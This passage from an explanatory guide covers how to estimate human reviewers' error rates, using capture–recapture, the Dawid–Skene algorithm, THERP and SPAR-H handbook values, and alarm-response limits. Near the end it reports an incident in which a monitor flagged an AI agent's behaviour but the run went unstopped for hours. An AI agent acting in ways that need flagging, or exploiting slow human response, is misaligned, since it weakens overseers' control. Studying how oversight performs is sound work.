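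Dependence between reviewers can also make the estimate too high. If two reviewers quietly divide the items between them, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate will include many errors that don't exist. False rejections inflate the estimate even more. If the organisation counted every rejection in the example as an error, it would have about 113 from A and 111 from B, with only 14 in common, and would estimate a total of about 900.

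Keeping two reviewers independent is difficult in ordinary work. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) describes focus groups in which intensive care nurses said the ward's layout made it hard to find a second checker and routine led to complacency. In a digital pipeline, software can at least assign the second reviewer and hide the first verdict. Checking every item twice would cost another $6,000 a day in the example, so double-checking a random sample is more realistic.

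### Latent-class models and Dawid and Skene's algorithm

With three or more reviewers per item, an organisation can estimate the correct verdicts and each reviewer's error rates together. Statisticians call this a *latent-class model*, because every item belongs to a class, erroneous or sound, that nobody observes directly. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published an algorithm for it, originally with medical data in mind. It needs no answer key and works as follows:

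1. Make a first guess at each item's class, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate the prevalence and each reviewer's *h* and *f*.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each item is erroneous.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each item as partly erroneous and partly sound according to its probability, until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the item is erroneous is *E* / (*E* + *S*). *E* is the prevalence *p* multiplied by *h* for each reviewer who rejected the item and by 1 − *h* for each who approved it. *S* is 1 − *p* multiplied by *f* for each rejection and by 1 − *f* for each approval.

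Suppose three reviewers with the example's error rates independently check all 2,000 items. The table shows the average result for a day.

| Reviewers who reject the item | Erroneous items | Sound items | Chance that such an item is erroneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.9 | 0.2 | 97% |
| 2 | 8.8 | 14.1 | 38% |
| 1 | 3.8 | 268 | 1.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1,698 | 0.03% |

A majority vote would label about 30 items as erroneous, half of them wrongly. Errors are so rare that an item rejected by two of the three reviewers is more likely to be sound than erroneous. The algorithm infers this from the pattern of agreement. If the verdicts matched these averages exactly, it would start from the majority vote's count of 30, estimate 24 errors after the first round and 23 after the second, and slowly approach the true number, 20.

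Two reviewers are too few because their verdicts on an item can combine in four ways, which gives only three independent proportions, while the model has five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each reviewer. Many different answers therefore fit the data equally well. Three reviewers give seven independent proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough. The model also fits equally well if "erroneous" and "sound" are swapped, so the analyst has to assume that reviewers do better than chance.

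The algorithm fails when reviewers share mistakes, because it assumes they err independently within each class. If no reviewer can see 4 of the 20 errors, it will class those 4 as sound and give a detection rate of 0.875, as capture–recapture does. If two of three moderators misread a rule on harassment in the same way, it may treat their reading as correct and assign a high error rate to the third, who reads the rule correctly. It also assumes a reviewer is equally likely to catch every error, so a mixture of obvious and subtle errors distorts the result.

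Rare errors also make estimation harder, since the example produces only about seven unanimous rejections per 6,000 reviews. An organisation can improve the estimates by including items with known answers and fixing their classes from the start. This helps keep the algorithm from treating a common opinion as correct, but it requires the same realistic test items as seeding.

### Values from a handbook

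Engineers sometimes need an error rate before any reviewer has started work. *Human reliability analysis* estimates how likely people are to fail at a task, so that a safety assessment can include human failures as well as failures of equipment such as pumps and valves. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) dates an influential method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), to a paper that Alan Swain presented in 1962.

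An analyst who uses THERP divides a task into steps, looks up a basic error probability for each, adjusts it for working conditions and for dependence on earlier steps, and combines the results. The main collection of values is the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which the NRC published as NUREG/CR-1278. Its values for a person who checks someone else's work include the following.

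| Type of check | Probability of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials | 0.10 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.20 |
| One-off check with a reason to be alert | 0.05 |
| Check that involves active participation, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |
| Routine check by a second checker | 0.50 |

*Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) describes the handbook's data as generic probabilities with ranges. For these checks, the range runs from a fifth of the listed value to five times it, so a listed 0.10 could mean anything from 0.02 to 0.50. Most measured miss rates are higher than 0.10, including the 20% to 30% typical of industrial inspection. A designer who took 0.10 at face value would expect 2 escaped errors a day in the example pipeline instead of 6.

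#### Adjusting for stress and the task

The handbook doubles the error probability of an experienced worker who follows a step-by-step procedure under a heavy workload. If the task also requires keeping track of a changing situation, it multiplies the probability by five.

A simpler method, SPAR-H, makes such adjustments easier to follow. In an NRC training course from 2009, its basic error probability is 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst multiplies this by a factor for each of eight conditions, such as available time, stress, complexity and training. If three or more conditions make errors more likely, a correction keeps the result below 1:

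probability = *bm* / (*b*(*m* − 1) + 1)

where *b* is the basic probability and *m* is the product of the factors. Deciding whether an item contains an error is closest to a diagnosis, so the method would give these miss rates for a review.

| Conditions | Product of factors | Predicted miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All normal | 1 | 1% |
| Barely enough time (10) | 10 | 10% |
| Barely enough time (10), moderate complexity (2), high stress (2) | 40 | 29% |
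| Barely enough time (10), high complexity (5), extreme stress (5) | 250 | 72% |

An analyst could therefore reproduce the example's 30% miss rate by choosing suitable ratings, but another analyst could justify a much lower or higher rate for the same reviewers. Handbook methods are more useful for identifying conditions that affect reviewers' accuracy, such as a lack of time, than for predicting *h*.

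SPAR-H also limits the estimated benefit of adding people. The analyst must assume at least moderate dependence for the third failure in a series of checks and at least high dependence for the fourth. If each checker would miss 30% of errors alone, the probabilities of those failures rise to at least 40% and 65%.

#### Comparisons with observed failures

An NRC study compared predictions from ASEP, a shortened form of THERP, with the performance of nuclear operators in simulator examinations. The operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. That is enough failures to test whether the predictions are right on average, but they are spread over too many kinds of task to test most individual values. The study did not examine whether operators would perform the same way in a real accident.

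The NRC has found that methods for estimating human error rest on different assumptions and often produce different results. For a newer method, NRC staff have collected data on human error through an extensive literature review.

Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, report that high-hazard industries trust two-person and independent checks despite a lack of evidence that they work. Watson and Sides helped review the checks at a British nuclear operator, where company data linked a large proportion of human failures to checking. Two-person checks had become superficial and habitual, and staff relied on someone else to notice errors. A handbook error rate for a careful check would have underestimated how often these checks failed.

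### The limit on credit for an alarm response

Chemical plants and refineries often use a cruder rule. In a *layer of protection analysis*, engineers list the independent safeguards against an accident and give each one a probability of failing when needed. By convention, they usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, and they need strong evidence to claim a lower failure rate. The figure covers the whole response, including noticing the alarm, working out what is wrong and acting in time.

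The convention limits how low a human error rate a designer may claim, so that a safety case cannot depend on a very low rate that nobody has demonstrated. It does not estimate how often people err. SPAR-H has a similar safeguard. Its final step, as the NRC describes it, applies a minimum value to the calculated probability.

In the example pipeline, the limit would allow a designer to claim a detection rate of at most 0.90. Review could then cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. If the organisation needed 0.01%, another safeguard would have to reduce the rate by a further factor of ten. A second reviewer could do this only if the two reviewers rarely missed the same errors.

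Even an error rate of 0.1 is optimistic for most review steps. An alarm signals that something is wrong and usually calls for a practised response, whereas an approval prompt appears whether or not the item contains an error.

### What to report about a review step

A detection rate is of little use to others unless they know the conditions it was measured in. A report on the example pipeline could contain the following.

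| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.70 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.75), from 323 seeded errors |
| False rejection rate | 0.05 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.06), from 1,825 sound items |
| Prevalence | 1% in ordinary work, 3% during the test |
| Review time | 3 minutes on average, with the spread and the latency listed separately |
| Load | 100 items a day per reviewer, utilisation 1.0 |
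| Item types | Invoices, with separate rates for wrong totals and wrong supplier names |
| Method | Seeded copies of past errors, a team of 20, eight working days, reviewers aware of the test but not of which items were seeded |

The intervals here are for the team as a whole. Each reviewer saw only about 16 seeded errors, so the margin of error for an individual is about 22 percentage points either way. Splitting the 323 errors equally between two types widens the margin for each type from 5 points to about 7. A report should therefore give the number of errors used to calculate each rate.

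The time it takes to stop the harm should be measured separately from review time. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours.

A detection rate measured under a normal workload may not hold in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 warnings for a team that reviews 50 a week, clearing them at the usual pace would take almost two years. The team would have to work much faster or leave most of them unread, and the rate measured at 50 a week would not apply in either case.

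Readers who know how *h* was estimated can judge whether the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low. Easy seeded errors, a re-reviewer who misses errors and reviewers who share blind spots all raise the estimate, so two methods that both give 0.85 could both be too high. Unconfirmed findings in a re-review lower it, so anyone reporting *h* should also state who checked the findings.
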